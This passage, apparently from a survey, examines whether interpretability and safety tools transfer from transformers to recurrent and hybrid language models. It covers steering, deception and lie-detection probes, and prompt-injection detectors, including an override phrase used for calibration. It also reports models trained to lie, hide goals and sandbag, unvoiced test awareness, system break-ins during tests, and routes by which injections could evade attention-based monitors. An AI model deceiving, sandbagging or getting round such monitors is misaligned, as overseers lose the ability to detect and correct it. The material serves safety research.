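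Researchers already use steering vectors in hybrids. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) computed them for 334 concepts in Qwen3.6-27B, using 48 texts with each concept and 48 without it. The study used them to test a tool that names the concept behind a vector, so its results don't show whether a hybrid is easier or harder to steer than a transformer.

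### Steering through the recurrent state

A recurrent model can also be steered through its state. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) computed the same difference of averages for the state and added it there. According to the published version, each Mamba layer has two states, one for the convolution and one for the recurrence, while RWKV-5 has a matrix for each head.

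State steering changed behaviour in both models. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had an effect slightly larger than steering either alone, but smaller than their separate effects combined. A change to the residual stream also alters what later layers write to their states, so the two methods probably overlap.

Adding a vector to the state once, before the answer begins, can be enough to steer the model, whereas the usual method adds the vector at every new token. In one example, Paulo and colleagues subtracted RWKV-5's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French". They added half the difference at the end of a request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. They give only a few such examples and no success rate. The French story also doesn't show how long the effect of the added vector lasts, because the story's opening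 French words alone would make more French likely.

Some other steering methods do depend on softmax. In a transformer, researchers can raise or lower the attention scores of selected words, but Gated DeltaNet layers have no such scores. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), which aims to reduce sycophancy and stubbornness, instead adjusts the write gate $\beta_t$, which controls how strongly a token updates the state:

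$$\beta_t'=\alpha\beta_t\ \text{ to suppress a token},\qquad \beta_t'=\beta_t+\rho(1-\beta_t)\ \text{ to amplify it},$$

with $\alpha$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.4 and both settings are 0.5, suppression lowers it to 0.2 and amplification raises it to 0.7. The method changes the gates only while the model reads the prompt, and the altered state then influences the answer.

### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

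The last step of a language model normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies this step to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Middle layers may represent the prediction in different coordinates, so the tuned lens first applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\,W_U .$$

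Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The lens then shows how the prediction develops from layer to layer.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for RWKV-4 3B. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. We would expect this if the method needs only a residual stream.

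Mamba's early layers were harder to read. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so in the first layers the lenses mostly return the current token. The tuned lens also did worse on Mamba than on RWKV-4 or Pythia at the same relative depth, at every size. Paulo and colleagues suspect the shared matrix causes this too. That is less convincing for the tuned lens, because its learned map could turn the current token's vector into a better guess at the next token. Mamba may also form its predictions in later layers than the other models do.

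### Recovering an answer the model misstates

Paulo and colleagues then trained models to give wrong answers and tested whether a probe could still find the right ones. They fine-tuned separate versions of Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B on each of eleven tasks with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob.

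They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here, an AUROC near 0 would mean that the probe's scores matched Bob's errors.

| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
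| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on Alice and Bob | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The paper's summary gives 0.52 for BTLM in the third row, but the eleven task scores in its appendix average 0.71.

The probes recovered hidden answers about as well from Mamba as from the transformer. Mamba's scores were slightly higher, but this is weak evidence that recurrent models are easier to probe, because it comes from one pair of models and the scores vary widely by task. In Mamba, the difference-of-averages probe scored 0.98 on judging sentiment but only 0.49 on modular addition and 0.52 on squaring. On hard modular addition questions, Mamba's own answers scored only 0.59 even with Alice in the prompt, so there was little for the probe to recover.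 On squaring, its answers scored 0.77, so the probe missed something the model could use, and BTLM had the same gap.

A related method did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM. Paulo and colleagues combined the probe scores from all layers and measured how unusual they were compared with the scores on Alice's easy questions. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM.

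### Moving a harm probe between architectures

Each of these probes was tested on the model it was trained on. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether a probe trained on a transformer would work in a model without attention. They studied two transformers (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), two recurrent models (Falcon-Mamba 7B and RWKV-6 7B) and one hybrid (Zamba2 7B).

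As with SAEs, the two models' coordinates don't match, so a probe needs a map from one to the other. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through both models and fitted the rotation that best aligned the activations. With one column per prompt in $X_s$ for the source model and $X_t$ for the target, it is

$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\;\|RX_s-X_t\|_F .$$

A rotation is a stricter test than a flexible linear map because it preserves every length and angle. Suppose the source model represents harm along (1, 0) and prompt length along (0, 1), while the target model represents them along (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), about six degrees apart. A flexible map can map the first pair exactly onto the second, which hides the difference between the models. A rotation keeps the two directions 90 degrees apart, so it can't match both. A flexible map can also stretch a faint signal in the source model into a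 strong one.

The main tests moved a harm probe from a transformer into Falcon-Mamba:

| Test | Falcon-Mamba's own probe | Transported probe |
|---|---|---|
| Matched harmful and harmless prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hardest category, left out of training | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | | 0.33 |

The matched prompts have similar wording and length, and a probe that used only surface features scored 0.54 on them. Both probes averaged 0.95 across the eight categories and tended to do worse on the same ones, and discrimination was the hardest. Harm probes from Llama also scored 1.00 in RWKV-6 and Zamba2, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 when the rotation came from mismatched prompts. These mismatched scores, including the 0.33, look like the scatter expected from arbitrary directions.

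Intervening on the transported direction also changed the target model's refusal rate more than intervening on a random direction did, which suggests that the transported direction plays a causal role in refusal.

The detection results are strong evidence that a harm probe can move between architectures, but weaker evidence that the two models share a whole representation of harm. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has more than 8 million free parameters, and Bosco and Srinivasan fitted it on at most 250 prompts. It can turn any one direction into any other, so a single shared axis between harmful and harmless prompts might be enough for a high score. Fully mismatched prompts don't rule this out because they also pair harmful prompts with harmless ones. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within the harmful and harmless groups. If the transported probe still scored near 1.00, pairing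 prompts by harmfulness alone would be enough to fit the rotation.

The map is also less rigid than it sounds, because Bosco and Srinivasan first rescaled every dimension in both models. Rescaling raised the cosine similarity between the direction transported from Mistral and Falcon-Mamba's own direction from 0.35 to 0.998.

A model can also recognise harm without refusing. A harm probe on Codestral-Mamba, a code model that rarely refuses, had an AUROC of 1.00, but adding the corresponding direction never produced a coherent refusal. A harm probe could therefore transfer between two models even if neither had learned to refuse.

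### Estimating the direction at the write site

The write site is the output of a layer's attention or recurrence before the model adds it to the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a direction estimated at the write site made models refuse more, while one estimated in the residual stream usually made their text incoherent.

Activations in the residual stream are much longer, so the result could come from the strength of the push. To check this, they kept its size fixed and varied where they estimated the direction and where they added it. The test used harmful prompts designed to get past refusals, and without steering both models complied with 98 percent of them. The table shows how often another model judged that they still complied:

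| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The 100 percent mostly reflects repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance. The first two Falcon-Mamba results must agree because the two pushes are the same operation, since a Mamba block adds nothing else to the residual stream. Mistral is therefore the real test of where to add the direction. With 100 prompts each, its two results are statistically indistinguishable, though they were distinguishable at some other strengths.

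An average difference in the residual stream may mix harm with topic and wording from earlier layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found something similar for persona vectors in transformers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the persona direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention output in layer 20. Beyond that layer, the directions from separate attention and MLP outputs were nearly unrelated.

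The rule has an exception in Llama, where steering with a direction estimated in the residual stream lowered compliance from 27.5 to 7.5 percent at a strength of 5 percent of the usual activation length. The text stayed coherent at that strength but began to break down when it was doubled. Directions from the residual stream therefore seem to have a narrower range of safe strengths, which also fits the moderate success Paulo and colleagues had when steering there.

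The finding also extends beyond the part of the layer that recurrent models replace. In both transformers, the output of an MLP, which doesn't mix tokens, gave an equally useful direction. These outputs seem to work because each is a single layer's new contribution.

Adding a vector four times as long as the usual activation to RWKV-6's residual stream left compliance at exactly 47.5 percent, whether the vector pointed in the refusal direction or a random one, and the text stayed coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the refusal direction has no effect in this model. But a vector that large should disrupt almost any model, so it is worth checking whether the change reached the later layers.

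A site that gives a good steering direction may not suit a detector, and vice versa. A probe on Llama's residual stream detected harm with an AUROC of 1.00, so the write-site rule mainly concerns steering. At Zamba2's Mamba layers, a direction estimated at the write site affected refusal, but a detector there flagged every harmless prompt that had the same framing as the test prompts. Training on such prompts fixed the detector at Zamba2's attention layers but not at its Mamba layers. A detector moved to a hybrid model therefore needs separate tests at each type of layer.

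The study's evidence is limited for some architectures, as it includes only one RWKV-6 model, one Zamba2 model and no Gated DeltaNet. The causal results were weaker in RWKV-6, where a random direction also had a sizeable effect, and were inconclusive at Zamba2's attention layers. Many of the harmful prompts were obvious, and scores of 1.00 cannot show differences between architectures.

### Probes with few labels

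A transported probe could be useful when there are few labelled examples for the new model. Bosco and Srinivasan compared two methods using the same 4 to 64 labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba. The first computed a harm direction from those prompts alone. The second used them to fit a flexible map from Llama, then transported a direction based on Llama's much larger set of labels. They tested both methods on detecting a category of harm that was absent from the labelled prompts.

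The transported direction did better than the direction made from scratch at every sample size. Its AUROC was 0.78 against 0.75 with 4 labelled prompts, and 0.92 against 0.87 with 64. With 64 prompts and a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught 74.2 percent of harmful prompts, against 62.8 percent. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts came from the same categories as the labelled ones, so it seems to come from kinds of harm that only Llama's labels covered.

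Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so instead of using transport, a developer could more simply run Llama's labelled prompts through Falcon-Mamba and train a probe on its activations. Transport would be more valuable for labels that do depend on the model, such as whether it believes what it is saying.

### Lie detectors in hybrid models

In *Telling FIBS*, the closest work on deception in hybrids, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They used nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families, all of which have recurrent layers. The training set has 163,016 transcripts, in which the false statements mostly contradict something earlier in the same text, so the labels can be reused for any model.

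The harder tests used lies that nobody could detect from the transcript alone. On politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China sometimes answer falsely, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of them, the probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.90 or more. Two more scored 0.81 and 0.83, and the last, which was trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics, scored 0.63.

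*Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the probe failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues found signs of this in the mathematics model, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the model's hidden behaviour. A high score may not require a probe, since asking the model whether it had told the truth and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two replies worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

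These results show that deception probes can work in large hybrids. The study has no transformer for comparison, so it can't show whether replacing attention makes the probes better or worse. For detecting agents working on a hidden side task, probes that read one token and one layer at a time did nearly as well as more complex ones in most of the larger models. In Kimi K3, however, an average of such linear probes scored 0.89, while probes that combined many tokens and layers scored 0.98. Recurrent layers might cause this gap by spreading the signal more widely, although Qwen3.5 also has them and showed no such gap.

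No study appears to have compared truthfulness or deception probes in a transformer and a hybrid with similar training. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would suit a first test with simple true and false statements. Training probes at the write sites of both softmax and recurrent layers would also show whether the unreliability of Zamba2's Mamba detector is specific to that model.

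## Which safety tools depend on the parts that change

Probes and steering vectors need only a residual stream, which hybrid models keep. Other safety tools use attention weights, which recurrent layers don't compute. The effect of a new architecture on a tool therefore depends mostly on what the tool reads:

| What the tool reads | Examples | In a hybrid | In a purely recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
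| The model's answers | LIME, Kernel SHAP, behavioural tests | Works as before | Works as before |
| Residual stream | Probes, SAEs, tuned lenses | Needs refitting | Needs refitting |
| Attention weights | Detectors of prompt injection | Covers only the softmax layers | Needs a substitute for the weights |
| Features and attention weights | Circuit tracing | Lacks the links through recurrent layers | Needs a substitute for the weights |

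Barez and colleagues similarly argue that the field's aims apply to any architecture, but that researchers developed most of its methods for the transformer's residual stream, MLPs and attention.

### A detector built on attention weights

In a prompt injection attack, a text that the model is processing, such as an email, contains instructions from an attacker. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that some heads then shift their attention from the user's instruction to the attacker's. Their detector works in three steps:

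1. **Choose the heads.** Run the model on 30 harmless sentences with the instruction to say a random word. Run it again with "Ignore previous instruction and say ..." added to each sentence. For each head, add up the attention that the prompt's last token gives to the real instruction. Keep the head if this total is clearly lower under attack.
2. **Score a new prompt.** Average the same total over the chosen heads to get the focus score.
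3. **Compare it with a threshold.** Flag the prompt if the focus score is too low.

With $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a head's total, the first step keeps a head if

$$\mu_{\text{normal}}-4\sigma_{\text{normal}}>\mu_{\text{attack}}+4\sigma_{\text{attack}} .$$

A head with means of 0.6 and 0.1 passes if both standard deviations are 0.05. Four standard deviations below the higher mean is 0.4, which is more than 0.3, the value four standard deviations above the lower mean. The head fails if both standard deviations are 0.07, because those values become 0.32 and 0.38.

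On five transformers with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.99 on one set of attacks and 0.97 on another. The choice of heads mattered a lot. In Llama 3 8B, using only the roughly 0.3 percent of heads selected by the rule gave an AUROC of 0.986 on the second set, compared with 0.821 using all heads.

Other tools also rely on attention maps. Lookback Lens, which Hung and colleagues cite, uses them to detect answers that the supplied text doesn't support. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on the full maps to distinguish harmless instructions from those that conflict with a higher-priority instruction.

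### The detector in gated and hybrid models

Attention weights can be misleading because an output gate can suppress a head's output. The focus score counts a head in full even when its gate is almost closed. Scaling each head's attention weights by its gate value would be a natural correction.

Gates also remove most of the attention sink, so the weight that went to the first token has to go elsewhere. This could change the total on the instruction and make the old threshold wrong. According to Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, the detector's public code uses a ratio instead, with $A(I)$ for the attention on the instruction and $A(D)$ for the attention on the data:

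$$\text{focus}=\frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)} .$$

An attention sink outside both parts doesn't affect this ratio. But a head that puts 2 and 1 percent of its attention on the two parts gets the same score as one that puts 60 and 30 percent on them, although the first hardly attends to either part.

Gated attention could make unsupported claims harder to detect. Wu and colleagues found that a transformer's retrieval heads mostly attend to the first token when the model makes up an answer. A detector could use this as a warning sign, but a gated head can shut off its output without attending to the first token, so the sign may be missing.

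Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested Attention Tracker on a transformer, Gemma 4 26B, and a hybrid, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which only 10 of the 40 layers have attention weights. They repeated the choice of heads for each model, which left 12 in the transformer and 19 in the hybrid. For each model they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format, and counted an attack as successful if the model did what the attacker asked.

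They also adapted four tools that read activations. PIShield is a probe for injected instructions, and the exposure probe looks for signs that an agent has just met one. The role probe measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system message internally. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) converts activations into words, which a classifier then checks for concepts related to attacks. The table gives each tool's AUROC:

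| Tool | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker detected successful attacks best in both models, so it can still work in a hybrid where three quarters of the layers are recurrent. It scored higher on the hybrid, but this doesn't show that recurrence helps, because the two models also differ in their training and in the attacks they received.

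The exposure probe gives a rough idea of what a developer could use in a model without attention weights. On successful attacks, it scored 0.076 below Attention Tracker in Qwen3.6 and 0.032 below it in Gemma 4. PIShield reads the same kind of activation at the end of the prompt but was much worse at detecting successful attacks on Qwen3.6, probably in part because it was trained on different examples. A probe that learns to recognise injected text will respond strongly to obvious attacks, which a model can often refuse.

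A transformer's attention weights show every transfer of information between tokens, but in a hybrid, an injected instruction can also reach the last token through the recurrent state, which the attention weights don't show. Most successful attacks in this test evidently changed the attention weights too, but an attacker could look for attacks that don't. A direct test would block the chosen heads from reading the injected text and count how many attacks still succeed.

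Attention Tracker can fail without any change of architecture. Kawasaki and Lee tried it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attacks sit inside long outputs from an agent's tools. Detection was near chance for most of the five transformers, though they used only about 50 samples. Their own version gives every head a weight,

$$w=\frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}-\mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}}+\sigma^2_{\text{normal}}},$$

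apart from a small correction for stability. This also makes use of heads that attend *more* to the instruction during an attack. It improved detection, but results on AgentDojo remained poor when the training data came from elsewhere. A low score on a new hybrid could therefore come from the type of prompt and have nothing to do with the recurrent layers.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing maps how a model reaches its answer to one prompt. It approximates the MLPs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. It then calculates how strongly each feature affects the others. To trace a feature's effect from one token to another, it keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run.

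Suppose feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ at token $s$. Its contribution to feature $j$ at token $t$ through one attention layer is

$$f_i\sum_h a^h_{t,s}\,\big(w_j\cdot W^h d_i\big),$$

where $W^h$ turns what head $h$ reads into what it writes, and $w_j$ is the direction that activates feature $j$. With a strength of 2, a single head with an attention weight of 0.5, and a product of 3 in the bracket, the contribution is 3. A full graph adds up the paths through all the layers.

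Fixing the attention weights makes the calculation linear, but the resulting graph doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the interesting step is choosing which option to attend to. The graph can show that the answer came from option B but not why the model picked B. Jermyn and colleagues are trying to explain attention scores by splitting queries and keys into matching features, and they describe this work as preliminary.

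They also trained transcoders whose features can each combine several heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. These transcoders use the model's own attention grids, so they too would need a replacement for those grids in a recurrent layer.

### Writing Mamba as an attention matrix

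The usual substitute is the implied attention matrix, an idea that Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, credit to Ali and colleagues. Starting from an empty state, the derivation takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
h_t&=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}B_s\,x_s,\\
y_t&=C_th_t=\sum_{s\le t}\big(C_tA_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}B_s\big)\,x_s,\\
\tilde a_{t,s}&=C_tA_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}B_s .
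\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$. When $s=t$, there are no factors of $A$, so the weight is $C_tB_t$. The result is exact, but Mamba has a separate grid of weights for every channel. Each $x_s$ has also already passed through the short convolution, so a large weight on one token can reflect information from the token before it.

The grid also doesn't show how tokens affect each other's weights. Suppose every $B$ and $C$ is 1, and $A$ is 0.9 at the second token and 0.5 at the third. The first token's weight at the third is then $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. If a different second token lowers $A$ to 0.1, that weight falls to 0.05. The change of second token caused this drop, but the second token's own weight is 0.5 in both cases.

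A standard Gated DeltaNet layer, as in Qwen3.5, also scales each new value by the write gate $\beta_s$, so its weights are

$$\tilde a_{t,s}=\beta_s\,k_s^{\top}M_{s+1}\cdots M_t\,q_t,\qquad M_r=\alpha_r(I-\beta_rk_rk_r^{\top}).$$

If a later token has the same key and fully erases the old entry, the earlier token's weight becomes zero.

With the keys, queries and gates held fixed, the layer is linear in its values, as circuit tracing requires. An injection detector would be harder to adapt because the weights on those values can be negative. With weights of 0.5 on the instruction and −0.4 on the data, the focus ratio would be 0.5 / (0.5 − 0.4) = 5. Using the weights' absolute values would keep the ratio between 0 and 1 but would count negative contributions as positive.

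Neither kind of grid is causal evidence by itself. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes studies in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns and got the same predictions, and others in which removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect. Researchers can get causal evidence by intervening on the grid, as Endy and colleagues did when they set entries of Mamba's implied matrix to zero.

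### Relevance propagation in MambaLRP

An attention grid covers only part of one layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, until every input token has a share. The shares should add up to the output score, a requirement called conservation.

The simplest version multiplies each input by its gradient. For an output of $3x_1+2x_2$ with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the shares are 3 and 4, which add up to the output of 7. In Mamba, the shares don't add up to the output at the activation function, the recurrence or the output gate. A gate multiplies two numbers, say 2 and 3, to give 6. Each number times its gradient is also 6, so the shares add up to 12.

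MambaLRP fixes each of these with a small change to the gradient calculation. At the gate, it treats half of the output as a constant, which gives shares of 3 and 3. In the recurrence, it treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, much as circuit tracing does with attention weights. It therefore uses the same weights as the implied matrix but also follows their effects through the gates, convolutions and later layers.

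Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP on Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using film reviews, short medical biographies, tweets, and pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. They also tested it on an image model. Its relevance shares added up to nearly the full output score, while those from the simple gradient method often didn't. They report that its explanations were more faithful than those from two methods based on the implied matrix. For one negative film review, MambaLRP gave most of the relevance to "so" and "disgusting", while some of the other methods spread it more widely.

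This is good evidence that MambaLRP improves on a raw grid for classifying short texts with Mamba, but it isn't a causal test of a mechanism. Because MambaLRP treats $A_t$ as a constant, it would give the second token in the example above no relevance for erasing the first, even though the erasure changes the output. Deleting the second token and running the model again would show the effect. The rules for gates should also apply to other architectures, but the tests did not include Gated DeltaNet.

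### What developers use in practice

The interpretability tools closest to everyday use mostly read activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved from trying to fully explain neural networks toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

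The shift came partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this kind of reasoning than earlier Claude models. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including those in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar turn toward practical problems by Google DeepMind's team. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect cheating on a task as it happens, though Goodfire has an interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools.

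*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Auditors used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed the findings with other methods.

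It is less clear how much such tools add to ordinary testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model better when they had access to the descriptions. Barez and colleagues cite a study that found no clear benefit to such agents from a different tool that turns activations into text.

These tools don't need attention weights, and some already work on hybrids. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* trained a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction in Qwen3.6-27B. The texts activated 89 percent of the SAE features that the model had not seen in training. Researchers can check each text by running it through Qwen3.6, whereas a verbal description is harder to check. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, demonstrate an improved Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B.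 Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether its production monitors have ever had to work across a change like the one from Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid.

### Checks after a change of architecture

A safety tool can stop working without producing an error. Barez and colleagues give the examples of a steering vector that no longer changes behaviour and a monitor whose features no longer match the concepts they used to track. A team that moves its tools to a new architecture would need to repeat several checks:

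| Check | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the tool reads the intended tokens | A bug in Attention Tracker's code misplaced the boundary between instruction and data in some models | Found in transformers |
| Choose the layer and site again | Harm detectors behaved differently at Zamba2's Mamba and attention layers | Experiment on one hybrid |
| Refit the tool | Harm probes lost their accuracy when the map between two models was wrong | Experiments on recurrent and hybrid models |
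| Reset the alarm threshold | Gates and recurrent layers can shift every score | Mostly inference |
| Test successful attacks separately | PIShield missed many of them in Qwen3.6 | Experiment on one hybrid and one transformer |
| Repeat the causal test | A probe found harm in Codestral-Mamba, but its direction did not produce refusals | Experiments on several architectures |
| Look for routes the tool does not cover | Recurrent layers can carry an injected instruction | Inference |
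| Compare the tool with behavioural safeguards on live data | The tool can fail without any warning | Recommendation by Barez and colleagues |

The best site depends on the tool as well as the model. In Qwen3.6, Gupta and Tembey used their selection procedure to pick layer 24 for PIShield and layer 18 for the exposure probe. They did not test sites carried over from an older model, so their results show that choosing a new site can work, but not how much accuracy would be lost by keeping the old one.

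AUROC cannot show whether an old threshold still works, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts score up to 0.4, attacks score at least 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. If the new architecture adds 0.2 to every score, the AUROC is still 1, but some harmless prompts are now flagged. At a million harmless prompts a day, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent means 9,000 more false alarms a day. Gupta and Tembey measured only AUROC, so old thresholds still have not been tested directly in a hybrid. The closest evidence comes from the harm detector in Zamba2, where retraining fixed the false alarms at the attention layers but not at the Mamba layers.

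The causal test also has to fit the new mechanism. Patching at the position used for a transformer would miss Mamba's delayed induction step, and ablation alone would miss the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B. A team that only repeats its old ablations could therefore reject a tool that reads from the right place.
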